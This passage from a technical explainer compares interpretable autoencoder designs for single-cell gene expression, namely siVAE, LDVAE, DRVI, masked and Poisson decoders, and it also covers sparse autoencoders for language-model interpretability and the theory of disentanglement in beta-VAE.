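Up to this point nothing connects the first entry of v to the first latent dimension of z, because g and h can mix the entries in any way. Choi and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective which, apart from a constant, equals

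−(γ/2) Σ (x − vᵢ · z_c)²,

averaged over the random draws of v and z. The sum runs over all cells and genes. The term asks the model to reconstruct the data a second time, directly from the dot product of the two short vectors. If it succeeds, the entries of v behave like PCA loadings. The default weight γ is 0.05, so each unit of squared error in this second reconstruction costs only 0.025 nats.

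The second reconstruction is linear in z, so PCA's limit applies to it, and a larger γ pushes the latent values towards a linear solution. As Choi and colleagues increased γ from 0 to 100, the accuracy of identifying cell types from the latent values moved smoothly from that of the unrestricted model to that of a fully linear version. siVAE's actual prediction still passes through g and h, so its loadings do not determine that prediction as LDVAE's do.

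To check the approximate loadings, Choi and colleagues compared them with the results of three methods that measure how strongly each output of siVAE's trained decoder depends on each input. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across the three methods and 0.98 for one of them, DeepLIFT. Applying the same methods to the encoder gave results that disagreed strongly with those from the decoder, so testing the encoder is a poor substitute for loadings. Training siVAE on 1.3 million brain cells with 27,998 genes took 2.5 days, about half the time needed to train a VAE and run the fastest of these methods on it.

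In a simulation of 300 genes, 250 belonged to five groups whose members varied together, and 50 varied independently. Genes in the same group had similar loadings, except for each group's central gene, and the 50 independent genes had loadings near zero. On real data, siVAE more accurately reconstructed genes that helped predict many others, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A compressed model reduces error most by recording patterns that many genes share, so the remaining error is mainly in genes that vary independently.

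Choi and colleagues then used each gene's reconstruction accuracy to estimate how closely it was connected to other genes in 41 human stem cell lines. For ten mitochondrial genes, this estimate correlated with how efficiently the cells developed into neurons (median correlation 0.53), but the genes' average expression did not.

### Two latent dimensions for 40 cell types

The main benchmark in the siVAE paper used 177,376 human fetal liver cells of 40 known types. Choi and colleagues compared siVAE with an ordinary VAE and two models with linear decoders, LDVAE and scETM, giving each model two latent dimensions. They split the cells into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. A classifier predicted the type of each test cell from the types of its 80 nearest neighbours in the latent space. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives rare cell types the same weight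 as common ones.

siVAE was about as accurate as the ordinary VAE. LDVAE and scETM were significantly less accurate, and in plots of their latent values, different cell types overlapped more. Choi and colleagues conclude that the two linear models pay a significant price for being interpretable.

The linear decoder accounts for only part of LDVAE's deficit relative to siVAE. The rest may come from LDVAE's output distribution and its lack of a gene encoder. LDVAE uses a negative binomial distribution, while siVAE uses a Gaussian for transformed expression values and did worse when given the negative binomial. A version of siVAE with linear decoders, a Gaussian distribution and no interpretability term did worse than standard siVAE but better than LDVAE.

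Classification accuracy also differs from reconstruction error. Suppose that a linear decoder with one latent dimension records only the horizontal position of each point on the circle. If the left and right halves of the circle are different cell types, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly. If the types are the upper and lower halves, the classifier does no better than chance. The squared error is ½ in both cases. In practice, the two measures can still improve together. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data*, observed that versions of scETM with a lower negative log-likelihood tended to group cell types somewhat better on one dataset, though they warn that this need not hold elsewhere.

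A linear decoder is particularly limited when it has only two latent dimensions. The average profiles of 40 cell types can span up to 39 dimensions, because each profile after the first may add a new direction. The linear decoder has to fit all of them on a plane (for LDVAE, a plane of log-ratios), whereas a nonlinear decoder can bend its two-dimensional surface to pass near many more of them. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, embeddings with two or three dimensions are for visualisation and not for further analysis. Common software defaults are 50 dimensions for PCA and 10 for scVI.

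Choi and colleagues ran one comparison with 64 latent dimensions. For each of 152 well-connected genes, they took the 20 genes that a method ranked as most closely related and measured how well these predicted the gene's expression. The genes selected using LDVAE explained 77.2% of the variance on average. After they excluded LDVAE and one other weak performer, the median across methods was 79.9%. This gap is much smaller than the one in cell classification, but the tasks differ, so the extra dimensions may not be the only reason.

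### LDVAE and scVI on other datasets

LDVAE and scVI share most of their design, so comparing them is more informative than the comparison with siVAE. Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested both on six datasets. They grouped the cells by their latent values and compared the groups with known cell types using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. They also used a score called kBET to measure how well each model mixed cells from different sources, such as laboratories or donors (higher values mean better mixing).

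| Dataset | Cell types, scVI | Cell types, LDVAE | Mixing, scVI | Mixing, LDVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse pancreas | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.516 | 0.148 |
| Human pancreas | 0.759 | 0.656 | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| Mouse organs | 0.670 | 0.608 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.434 | 0.476 |
| Major depression | 0.541 | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.277 |
| Mouse retina | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.073 | 0.022 |

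scVI matched the cell types better on five datasets, by between 0.002 and 0.103, and LDVAE did better on the sixth by 0.125. The averages are 0.78 and 0.75. scETM, despite its linear decoder, scored higher than scVI on all six. Its poor result with two latent dimensions in the siVAE benchmark may partly reflect that setting. scETM's latent values are proportions that sum to 1, which would leave only one free number per cell.

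LDVAE's mixing scores were far worse than scVI's on the mouse pancreas data, which combine different mouse strains, and on the human pancreas data, which combine sequencing technologies. According to scvi-tools, LDVAE is less able to integrate data with complex batch effects. A linear decoder adds a fixed amount to a gene's score for each source of data, whatever the cell type. If a technology distorts a gene's counts in one cell type but not in another, the fixed amount cannot correct both, whereas scVI's network can make a different correction for each.

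In 2024, Zhao, Lalchand and colleagues compared scVI and LDVAE, each with ten latent dimensions. One dataset contained 100,000 blood cells of 18 types from a COVID-19 study. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the known cell types, averaged 0.538 for scVI and 0.458 for LDVAE over three training runs. scVI's score on this index varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.053. The gap was smaller on normalised mutual information, which also measures agreement with the known types (0.722 against 0.690). LDVAE scored slightly higher than scVI (0.578 against 0.544) on a third measure, which rewards compact and well-separated cell types.

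LDVAE grouped cells better than scVI on the second dataset, a simulation with seven cell types. Its adjusted Rand index was 1.000, compared with 0.805 for scVI. The linear decoder suited this dataset because the average profiles of seven cell types need at most six flat dimensions, and the model had ten. The scores on both datasets measure how well the models group cells, not how accurately they reconstruct gene counts.

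A 2025 test comes closer to measuring predicted expression. *Deep learning-aided inter-species-comparison reveals shared and distinct molecular patterns in cynomolgus monkey* used LDVAE and the nonlinear scGen to convert the gene expression of monkey blood cells into a human equivalent. For each cell type, the researchers calculated the difference between the species in the latent space, added it to the monkey cells' latent values and decoded the result. They then ranked the genes by average expression and correlated this ranking with the one from real human cells. LDVAE's correlation was lower than scGen's for every cell type, and the researchers used only scGen for the rest of their analysis. But they had data from only two monkeys and two humans, and scGen differs from LDVAE in other ways, including its output distribution.

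Nonlinear models have also improved since Svensson and colleagues made their comparison. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) trained nonlinear VAEs of three sizes. The largest, with 270 million parameters, had about 17% lower reconstruction error on the training dataset than the smallest, with 20 million. Mean squared error, which the paper reports separately, also fell. LDVAE's gap to the best nonlinear model is therefore probably wider than it was in 2020. For a fixed set of genes, a linear decoder can grow only by adding latent dimensions, and each one adds a column of loadings for the biologist to interpret. The linear autoencoder in *OCCAM*, with 256 latent dimensions and 44,728 genes, has more than 11 million loadings.

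## Which designs keep a readable decoder at a lower cost?

We can read a nonlinear decoder if we can separate each latent dimension's contribution to the output from the others', since a curved contribution is no harder to plot than a straight one. DRVI allows curved contributions but requires them to be additive, whereas siVAE keeps a fully nonlinear decoder and adds only approximate loadings. Other designs keep the decoder linear and reduce how much people have to read. VEGA and expiMap use known gene sets to fix most loadings at zero. Sparse models have hundreds or thousands of latent dimensions but use only a few for any one data point.

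### Adding up separate contributions

Suppose an image contains two soft blobs, and four latent dimensions encode their positions. If brightness adds where the blobs overlap, a decoder can draw each blob from its own two dimensions and sum the two pictures. This is called an additive decoder. The effect of one blob's horizontal position still depends on that blob's vertical position, but not on the other blob. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) gives conditions under which an additive decoder that reconstructs the data exactly must have recovered the right groups of latent dimensions, although it may reorder the groups and transform the values within each one. Gene counts are too noisy for exact reconstruction, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

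DRVI (Disentangled Representation Variational Inference), which Moinfar and Theis released in 2024, applies the same idea to gene expression. According to scvi-tools' *DRVI*, the model keeps scVI's encoder, prior and output distributions and changes only the decoder. By default each latent dimension forms its own group. Group j produces a score aᵢⱼ for gene i from its own latent value alone, and the decoder combines the scores by log-sum-exp:

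aᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ).

The softmax then turns the combined scores into shares, as in scVI. The exponential in the softmax cancels the logarithm, which leaves

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ Σⱼ exp(aₖⱼ).

Each group adds a positive amount, exp(aᵢⱼ), to gene i, and the softmax divides each gene's sum by the total over all genes. A neural network computes these amounts, so they can rise, level off or fall as the latent value changes.

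In an example with three genes and two groups, we fix the second group's latent value so that it adds 1, 3 and 1 to the genes, and raise the first group's latent value z₁ from 0 to 2.

| z₁ | Amounts from group 1 | Sum of both groups | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 2 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |

The first step adds 3 to the first gene and the second step adds only 1. A short curve for each gene can describe this, but a single loading can't. The curve is the same whatever value the second group has. The other two genes' shares fall because of the softmax, as in LDVAE.

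Only the changes in a group's contribution along a latent dimension are safe to compare, not the total amounts. At z₁ = 2, for example, group 1 appears to supply five sixths of the first gene's expression. If we subtracted 0.5 from group 1's contribution to that gene everywhere and added it to group 2's, the predictions would stay the same, but group 1's share would fall to three quarters. Similarly, only differences between loadings are safe to compare in LDVAE.

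### What the additive form gives up

DRVI can decode each group nonlinearly, so one latent dimension could follow the loop of the cell cycle, for which a linear decoder needs two. Its restriction is on how dimensions combine. In LDVAE, effects on a gene multiply (before the softmax rescales them). If one program would double a gene's expression and another would triple it, LDVAE predicts six times the original expression in a cell where both are active. DRVI adds the increases of 100% and 200%, so it predicts four times the original expression.

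Which of the two fits better depends on the gene. Suppose cells express a gene only when two signals are both present, and all four combinations of signals are equally common. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplication can reproduce this pattern as closely as we like. The best fit from a sum of two positive amounts is 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔, which leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. DRVI could avoid this error by using a third latent dimension for the combination, or by putting both signals in one group, though that group would be harder to read. The library also offers an average in place of log-sum-exp. Because the scores are on a log scale, averaging them makes the groups' effects multiply, as in LDVAE, but each effect can still be nonlinear.

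It is less clear how much reconstruction error this adds on real data. DRVI is similar enough to scVI that fitting both to the same counts and comparing their negative log-likelihoods on held-out cells would isolate the effect of the decoder. The evaluation code in Theis Lab's *DRVI reproducibility* instead covers disentanglement and the integration of data from different sources. It uses six datasets, including immune cells, a lung atlas and a CRISPR screen. It lists scVI, a conditional VAE, and the linear methods PCA, ICA and MOFA for comparison, but not LDVAE, so these benchmarks can't show whether DRVI improves on a linear decoder with the same encoder and count distribution.

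DRVI leaves the training objective unchanged, which may be an advantage for gene expression. *GAHIB* (2026) tested several penalties that push latent dimensions towards independence, and used normalised mutual information to measure how well the latent values grouped known cell types. The score was 0.647 without a penalty, 0.649 with a mild one, and 0.404 with a stronger one on total correlation (a measure of dependence among the latent dimensions). The paper's explanation for the drop is that gene programs are correlated, so a model can only make them look independent by reconstructing less accurately.

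### Reading a DRVI model

DRVI has no loading matrix, so the software computes a table of gene scores after training. scvi-tools' *Disentangled representation learning with DRVI* demonstrates this on 32,484 immune cells and 2,000 genes, using 128 latent dimensions. One kind of score comes from latent traversal, which varies each dimension, decodes the result and records how strongly and specifically each gene responds. Another averages each dimension's effect over the observed cells. Both kinds score the two directions of a dimension separately, because a nonlinear effect can differ in size between them.

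On the negative side of dimension 3, the traversal scores are 4.5 for FGFBP2 and 2.2 for GNLY, a marker of natural killer cells. The B-cell marker CD79A scores 0.86 on the negative side of dimension 4. The choice of score matters a good deal. GNLY's traversal score on dimension 3 is about 176 times its score on dimension 1, but its average effect over the observed cells is only 2.3 times as large. Traversal scores emphasize specificity and are better for naming a program, while the averages show more fully which genes a dimension affects.

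Many of DRVI's latent dimensions end up unused. *A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood* (2025) fitted DRVI with 256 latent dimensions to blood cells exposed to cytokines, the proteins immune cells use as signals. The researchers counted a dimension as active if its absolute value exceeded 1 in at least one cell, and 147 dimensions passed. Of these, 133 had at least one gene with a score of 0.5 or more. This proportion is high, but one gene above a chosen threshold is weak evidence that a dimension means anything. The researchers also tested whether each program's activity differed between treated and control cells, which is stronger evidence because the model was not trained to predict the treatment labels. They built the encoder to favour positive latent values, which has the same advantage as in LDVAE's logistic-normal version.

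### Dimensions with names before training

Biologists have collected many lists of genes that act together, such as the genes in a signalling pathway. A masked decoder assigns one latent dimension to each list. The prediction for gene i is

x̂ᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ,

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if gene i is in set j and 0 otherwise. Training can adjust only the loadings that the mask leaves open. With 2,000 genes and 300 sets of 50 genes each, for example, 15,000 of 600,000 loadings remain, and each column already has a name.

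*Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics* (Wagle, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes how VEGA builds its latent space from gene sets in this way to detect which sets are active. expiMap trains a sparsely connected VAE on large reference collections of cells, then looks for active gene programs in a new dataset. pmVAE trains a separate VAE for each pathway, so each part of the model is named after a pathway, but the effects within it don't have to be linear.

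Every masked linear decoder is also an ordinary linear decoder, so with the same number of latent dimensions its squared error can't be lower than PCA's. How much higher it is depends on the gene sets. Suppose one program controls genes A, B, C and D equally, gene E varies independently, and all five have a variance of 1. An unrestricted linear decoder with two latent dimensions reconstructs all of them perfectly. Now suppose a masked decoder's first gene set lists only A, B and C, and its second lists D and E. The first dimension reconstructs A, B and C perfectly. The second can reconstruct either D or E but not both, because they vary independently, so the decoder loses one of the five units of variance.

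Accuracy falls, and the dimension names can also become misleading. Squared error doesn't favor fitting the second dimension to E's signal over D's. If the dimension follows D, it will be labelled with the second set but record the activity of the first program. A dimension's name in a masked decoder therefore identifies the genes it may affect, but a biologist has to check the fitted loadings to see which ones it does affect.

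A gene set that lists too many genes usually does less harm than one that omits some, because training can shrink an unnecessary loading towards zero but cannot restore one that the mask has removed. An extra gene can still mislead if the real program is inactive in the dataset, because the dimension can then follow that gene alone. Overlapping sets are also a problem because, if two sets contain the same genes, the model can divide their activity between the two dimensions in any proportion, or swap the dimensions, without changing its predictions. Unless the loadings must be positive, the mask also leaves their sign open, so a high latent value may mean that a pathway is less active.

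One remedy for incomplete sets is to add a few latent dimensions with no mask. These can pick up uncatalogued programs, but too many of them may also absorb variation that belongs to the named dimensions. Another remedy is to let genes outside a set have loadings, with a penalty on each loading. This recovers gene D in the example above if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. A masked decoder seems most suitable for testing whether a known pathway is active, and least suitable when the cells may be using programs that no set describes.

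### Many latent dimensions, few of them active

The squared-error limit on a linear decoder disappears once the decoder has enough latent dimensions. With 256 independent columns, it can reproduce any 256-pixel image. A sparse model has more columns than outputs but sets most of the latent values to zero for each data point. It keeps all the loadings, whereas a masked decoder removes some of them.

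The circle from the previous section, where one latent dimension left half of the variance unexplained, shows why this helps. If the linear decoder has 12 columns pointing in evenly spaced directions, and each data point uses only the nearest one, with a positive latent value, the average squared error falls to about 2% of the variance. A single column still explains each data point. The decoder is still linear, and the nonlinearity comes from the encoder's choice of column.

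Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, obtain sparsity by changing the distribution of the latent values. Each latent value is a count drawn from a Poisson distribution, as if it were the number of times a nerve cell fires. Dimension j has a learned prior rate rⱼ, and the encoder multiplies this by a factor δⱼ that depends on the input, which gives the rate λⱼ = rⱼδⱼ. The KL term between two Poisson distributions is

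rⱼ f(δⱼ), where f(y) = 1 − y + y log y.

With a prior rate of 0.1, a dimension with a rate of 0 adds 0.1 nats to the loss, while one with a rate of 2 adds about 4.1. Training therefore pushes the model toward using few dimensions at a time, without a separate sparsity penalty.

For a linear decoder x̂ = Wz, the whole loss has a closed form:

‖x − Wλ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖wⱼ‖² + β Σⱼ rⱼ f(δⱼ).

The first term is the squared error of the average reconstruction. The second is the error from sampling the counts, whose variance equals their mean because they are Poisson. The last is the KL term, weighted by β. Doubling all the rates and halving the decoder's columns reduces the sampling error without changing the average reconstruction, but it doubles the KL term.

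Vafaii and colleagues also used the exact formula to check training. VAEs normally estimate the loss from random samples, which is awkward for whole-number counts, so they used a smooth approximation to the counts during training. The resulting losses were within 1% of the best achieved on all three datasets. The straight-through estimator, a common shortcut for discrete values, gave losses 7% to 13% higher.

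### The Poisson model against the Gaussian one

Vafaii and colleagues trained their models on 16 by 16 pixel patches from photographs, with 512 latent dimensions for 256 pixels. Each column of the decoder is a picture we can look at directly. The Gaussian VAE learned the principal components. The Poisson VAE learned small striped patterns, each with its own position, orientation and width, similar to those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The models also differed in the share of their latent dimensions that carried information. The table gives this share for models with a linear encoder, along with a VAE that uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero than a Gaussian.

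| Dataset | Poisson | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 98.4% | 18.8% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.9% | 19.3% | 10.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The Gaussian model's low figures are only partly a failure, because extra latent dimensions don't help once it has one for each principal component. On the patches, at most half of its 512 dimensions could be useful.

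The researchers plotted squared error against a sparsity score, which is 0 for a latent dimension that responds equally to every image and 1 for a dimension that responds to only one. The Gaussian VAE had a sparsity of 0.37. With β at 0.6, a Poisson VAE matched its squared error with a sparsity 1.7 times as high, even though the Gaussian model had a more powerful encoder. Giving the Poisson VAE the same type of encoder raised the factor to 2.4. The Poisson VAE was therefore sparser than an ordinary VAE without having a higher squared error, at least for these patches and this setting.

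Classical sparse coding searches for the best latent values for each image separately. At about the same sparsity, the best sparse coding model had a far lower squared error than the Poisson VAE. When Vafaii and colleagues ran this search with the Poisson VAE's decoder columns, the gap nearly closed. So the decoder was almost as good as the classical one, and most of the lost accuracy came from the encoder, which failed to find the best latent values. A better encoder could recover that accuracy without making the columns any harder to read.

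Part of the sparsity comes from forbidding negative values. When Vafaii and colleagues set the Gaussian model's negative latent values to zero, its sparsity rose from 0.37 to 0.69. Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, used a rectified Gaussian model of this kind to find out what the Poisson distribution adds. As they raised β, the Poisson VAE became steadily sparser, while the rectified Gaussian model's sparsity did not change. The Gaussian KL term depends on how far a latent value moves from its prior mean and not on how large it is, so raising β does not specifically push that model's latent values to zero. In the Poisson model, β controls the trade-off between reconstruction and the number of active dimensions.

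### Sparse autoencoders for language models

The same combination of a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder has become a common tool for studying language models. Inside such a model, each word or word fragment has an activation vector h at every layer, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands this vector into a longer list of latent values, most of them zero, and rebuilds it. In the simplest version,

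z = max(0, Vh + c) and ĥ = Wz + b,

where V and W are matrices and c and b are fixed vectors. SAEs are usually not variational. The encoder outputs a single value for each latent dimension instead of a distribution, and there is no prior and no KL term.

A column of W is harder to interpret here than in LDVAE. A biologist can interpret a loading on the gene FOXP3 because the gene has a known role, but the 317th entry of an activation vector has no such meaning by itself. Researchers therefore interpret a latent dimension by collecting texts that activate it, or by adding its column to the activation vector and observing how the language model's output changes (steering).

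The training loss for the simplest version is the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the latent values:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σⱼ zⱼ.

A larger α leaves fewer latent dimensions active and raises the reconstruction error, but part of this increase is avoidable. Suppose a single column of length 1 would reconstruct an activation vector perfectly with z = 3. The loss, (3 − z)² + αz, is then smallest at z = 3 − α/2. With α = 1, the latent value shrinks from 3 to 2.5, which adds a squared error of 0.25 even though the right dimension is active. Top-K SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k largest latent values and setting the others to zero. JumpReLU SAEs avoid it by setting only the values below a learned threshold to zero. Both designs still lose whatever the inactive dimensions would have contributed to the reconstruction.

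Squared error does not show how much that loss matters to the language model. A more direct test is to replace h with ĥ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. Suppose its average negative log-likelihood rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, and deleting the layer's activations would raise it to 10. Researchers might report that the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss, since it avoids 7.8 of the 8 nats of damage. The remaining 0.2 nats could still be a serious decline, because the 97.5% is relative to a model with no activations at that layer, which is a very low standard of comparison.

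### One concept, many latent dimensions

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latent dimensions of SAEs correspond to known concepts. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

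Most latent dimensions helped a classifier predict only one concept. But the information about a concept was usually spread over many dimensions, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. An SAE user who finds one latent dimension for past tense may therefore have found only a fraction of what the model represents about tense.

Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels, identified the concepts considerably better than SAEs did, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training sentences. The type of SAE also mattered, since those trained on the differences between pairs of sentences kept their accuracy even when two concepts were perfectly correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. The case for masked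 decoders in biology is similar, and in both fields the unsupervised model is more useful for finding things that nobody has listed.

The steering results were less favourable than the classifier results. When Mueller and colleagues changed the latent dimension most closely related to one concept, other concepts often changed too. Yet the dimensions barely interacted, meaning changing two of them together had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects.

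Simple geometry can produce both results. Suppose that later layers of the language model detect tense along the direction (1, 0) and sentiment along (0.6, 0.8), and that the SAE's column for past tense is (1, 0). Adding this column raises the tense signal by 1 and the sentiment signal by 0.6. Adding a second column has its own effects and doesn't change these. The tense dimension may be active only in past-tense sentences, and so appear perfectly specific when measured with a classifier, even though its column points partly along the sentiment direction.

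## How does beta-VAE push latent dimensions to separate?

The steering results for sparse autoencoders showed that a readable decoder column can still change several concepts at once. Beta-VAE lacks readable weights but is designed to make each latent dimension represent one generative factor.

### From a limit to a multiplier

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, began with a constrained problem. Training should reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit ε:

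maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) < ε.

The usual method for such problems is to charge for every unit above the limit. If the charge is β per nat, the quantity to maximise becomes

E[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ε).

The term βε does not depend on the encoder or the decoder, so dropping it leaves the best networks unchanged. The result is the beta-VAE objective:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

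With β = 1, the beta-VAE objective is the ELBO. With a larger β, it is still a lower bound on log p(x), but a looser one, because the KL term cannot be negative.

The multiplier β is also the rate at which the best achievable log-likelihood rises as the limit ε increases. At β = 4, an extra nat in the code is worthwhile only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by at least 4 nats, compared with 1 nat in an ordinary VAE. Researchers normally choose β and let training determine the KL term, so they don't need to set ε.

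If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance τ², the beta-VAE objective equals −(squared error)/(2τ²) − β KL, apart from a constant. Dividing it by β gives −(squared error)/(2βτ²) − KL, which is the objective of an ordinary VAE whose decoder has variance βτ². Raising β is therefore equivalent to assuming noisier pixels. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2024) uses this equivalence to explain why a higher β makes reconstructions blurrier.

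A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the model. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for simple shapes and 250 for photographs of faces. To make values more comparable, they multiplied β by the number of latent dimensions and divided by the number of input values. This gives about 0.01 for the shapes (10 latent dimensions, 4,096 pixels) and 0.65 for the faces (32 latent dimensions, 12,288 colour values). The two models also used different output distributions, so the normalised values are still only roughly comparable.

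### A round prior has no preferred directions

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a large β should make the latent dimensions more independent, because it pulls the code more strongly towards a prior under which they are independent. A large β also tightly limits the information in the code, which favours an efficient code. If independent generative factors produced the data, the most efficient code might use a separate dimension for each factor. Higgins and colleagues found that latent dimensions very often matched intuitive factors, but cautioned that this match is not guaranteed. They also noted that independence is not sufficient, since methods such as PCA find independent components that generally don't match the factors.

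The hypothesis does not explain why the factors should lie along the latent axes. A standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so a penalty towards it cannot favour one set of axes over another. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, illustrate this with a face model whose three latent dimensions are the angle of the head a, skin brightness s and hair length h. A rotation can turn the first dimension into

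0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h

and mix the other two in a similar way. If the decoder undoes the rotation before drawing the face, every image stays the same, but none of the dimensions has a simple meaning any more. Rolínek and colleagues prove that rotating the encoder's distribution and the decoder together changes neither log p(x) nor the ELBO when the prior is a standard Gaussian. The KL term does not change either, so multiplying it by β makes no difference.

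Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add an argument based on normalising flows, which are invertible networks that convert Gaussian noise into data. Training a flow penalises dependence among its latent dimensions, just as training a VAE does, yet standard flows generally don't separate the generative factors, so something other than this penalty must select the directions in a VAE.

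### Latent dimensions as noisy channels

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* treats each latent dimension as a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends a mean μ, the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives the sum. The KL term limits how much information gets through. The encoder can lower the KL term by moving the means of different images closer together or by increasing σ. Either change makes the distributions of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a value that could equally have come from another image.

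Such a mix-up increases reconstruction error least when the two images look alike. A strong KL penalty therefore favours codes that place similar images next to each other. On the dataset of soft round blobs, a beta-VAE with β = 150 represented the blob's position in two latent dimensions, and small steps along either of them moved the blob only slightly. The ordinary VAE used four dimensions, and its blob jumped at some points in the latent space. Near those points, some decoded images contained two blobs.

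Placing similar images together still doesn't determine the axes, because rotating the latent space leaves all distances unchanged. The paper attributes the axes to differences in how much each factor improves the reconstruction. If the decoder draws a small shape a few pixels away from its true position, many pixels are wrong, while an error in the shape's rotation affects fewer. With very little capacity, a model should therefore encode only the position. As capacity grows, it should encode the position more precisely until another factor, such as size, offers a larger improvement per nat.

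The researchers tested this on dSprites, a set of 737,280 images of white hearts, ovals and squares on a black background. The images cover every combination of 3 shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Instead of an encoder, the model received the true factors. It multiplied each one by a learned number, added noise of a learned size and passed the results to a decoder. The training objective was

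E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL − C|,

with γ large enough to keep the KL term close to the target C. During training, the researchers raised C steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats.

| KL term (nats) | What the model reconstructed |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position |
| 7.3 | Position and size |
| 15.4 | Position, size and shape |
| 23.8 | Position, size, shape and rotation |

Below 5 nats, the model divided all its capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. It began allocating capacity to size at about 6 nats. At 23.8 nats, the reconstructions were high quality. Uniquely identifying each of the 737,280 images would need only 13.5 nats, but Gaussian channels need extra capacity to keep neighbouring values distinct.

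The experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding. It can't show that an encoder would find these factors, because the researchers supplied them, each with its own channel. (They later trained beta-VAE itself with a rising target, to recover some of its lost accuracy.)

For an ordinary encoder, the paper suggests that the shape of the noise keeps the factors apart. The encoder outputs one σ for each latent dimension, and the noise is independent across dimensions, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. A good code needs little noise on position but can tolerate more on size, and the encoder can give them different amounts of noise only if they occupy different dimensions.

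### Why the decoder's columns become orthogonal

Rolínek and colleagues proved this suggestion, and their proof also shows why the symmetry argument fails for VAEs used in practice. The ELBO stays the same under rotation only if the encoder can rotate its noise too. Rotating noise with σ = 0.05 in one dimension and 0.2 in the other makes the noise in the two dimensions correlated, which an encoder with diagonal covariance cannot represent. Kingma and Welling's closed-form formula for the KL term assumes this kind of encoder. Rolínek and colleagues suspect that people adopted diagonal covariance for computational convenience, which is why they call the effect an accident in their title.

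The argument begins with the reconstruction error that the noise causes. For small noise, the decoder is nearly linear around each image's mean code, and the expected squared error from the noise is

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖².

Here cⱼ is column j of the decoder's Jacobian, the pattern of pixel changes that a small step along latent dimension j produces. The column's length ‖cⱼ‖ measures how strongly the dimension affects the image.

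The next step concerns the KL term. Trained VAEs tend to divide their latent dimensions into unused ones, with μ near 0 and σ near 1, and precise ones, with σ far below 1. For the precise dimensions, σ² is negligible next to −log σ², so the KL term is approximately

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

In Rolínek and colleagues' tests, this approximation stayed within 3% of the true KL term for at least 90% of the training time. Rotating the means does not change the sum of their squares, so holding the KL term constant also holds the product of the σⱼ constant. The encoder can then reduce the noise in one dimension only by increasing it in another.

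The error this fixed budget causes depends on the axes. Rolínek and colleagues use a linear decoder with two latent dimensions and three outputs, whose columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths of the columns are 50 and 3, so the error from noise is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². If the product σ₁σ₂ must equal 0.01, the best choice gives less noise to the more influential first dimension, with σ₁ = 0.05 and σ₂ = 0.20, and the error is 0.245.

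Rotating the latent space by 45° changes the squared lengths of the two columns to 30.5 and 22.5. Both dimensions now affect the output strongly, so neither can tolerate much noise. The best values of σ are 0.09 and 0.11, and the error rises to 0.524. The original axes are close to optimal, but a rotation of about 5° is slightly better because the original columns are not at right angles.

| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Angle between columns | Lowest error from noise |
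|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 and 3.0 | 109° | 0.245 |
| Rotated by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 26° | 0.524 |
| Rotated by about 5° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 90° | 0.232 |

An encoder with full covariance could rotate its noise to suit any of these axes. Its error would be 0.232 in all three cases, so no rotation would be better than another.

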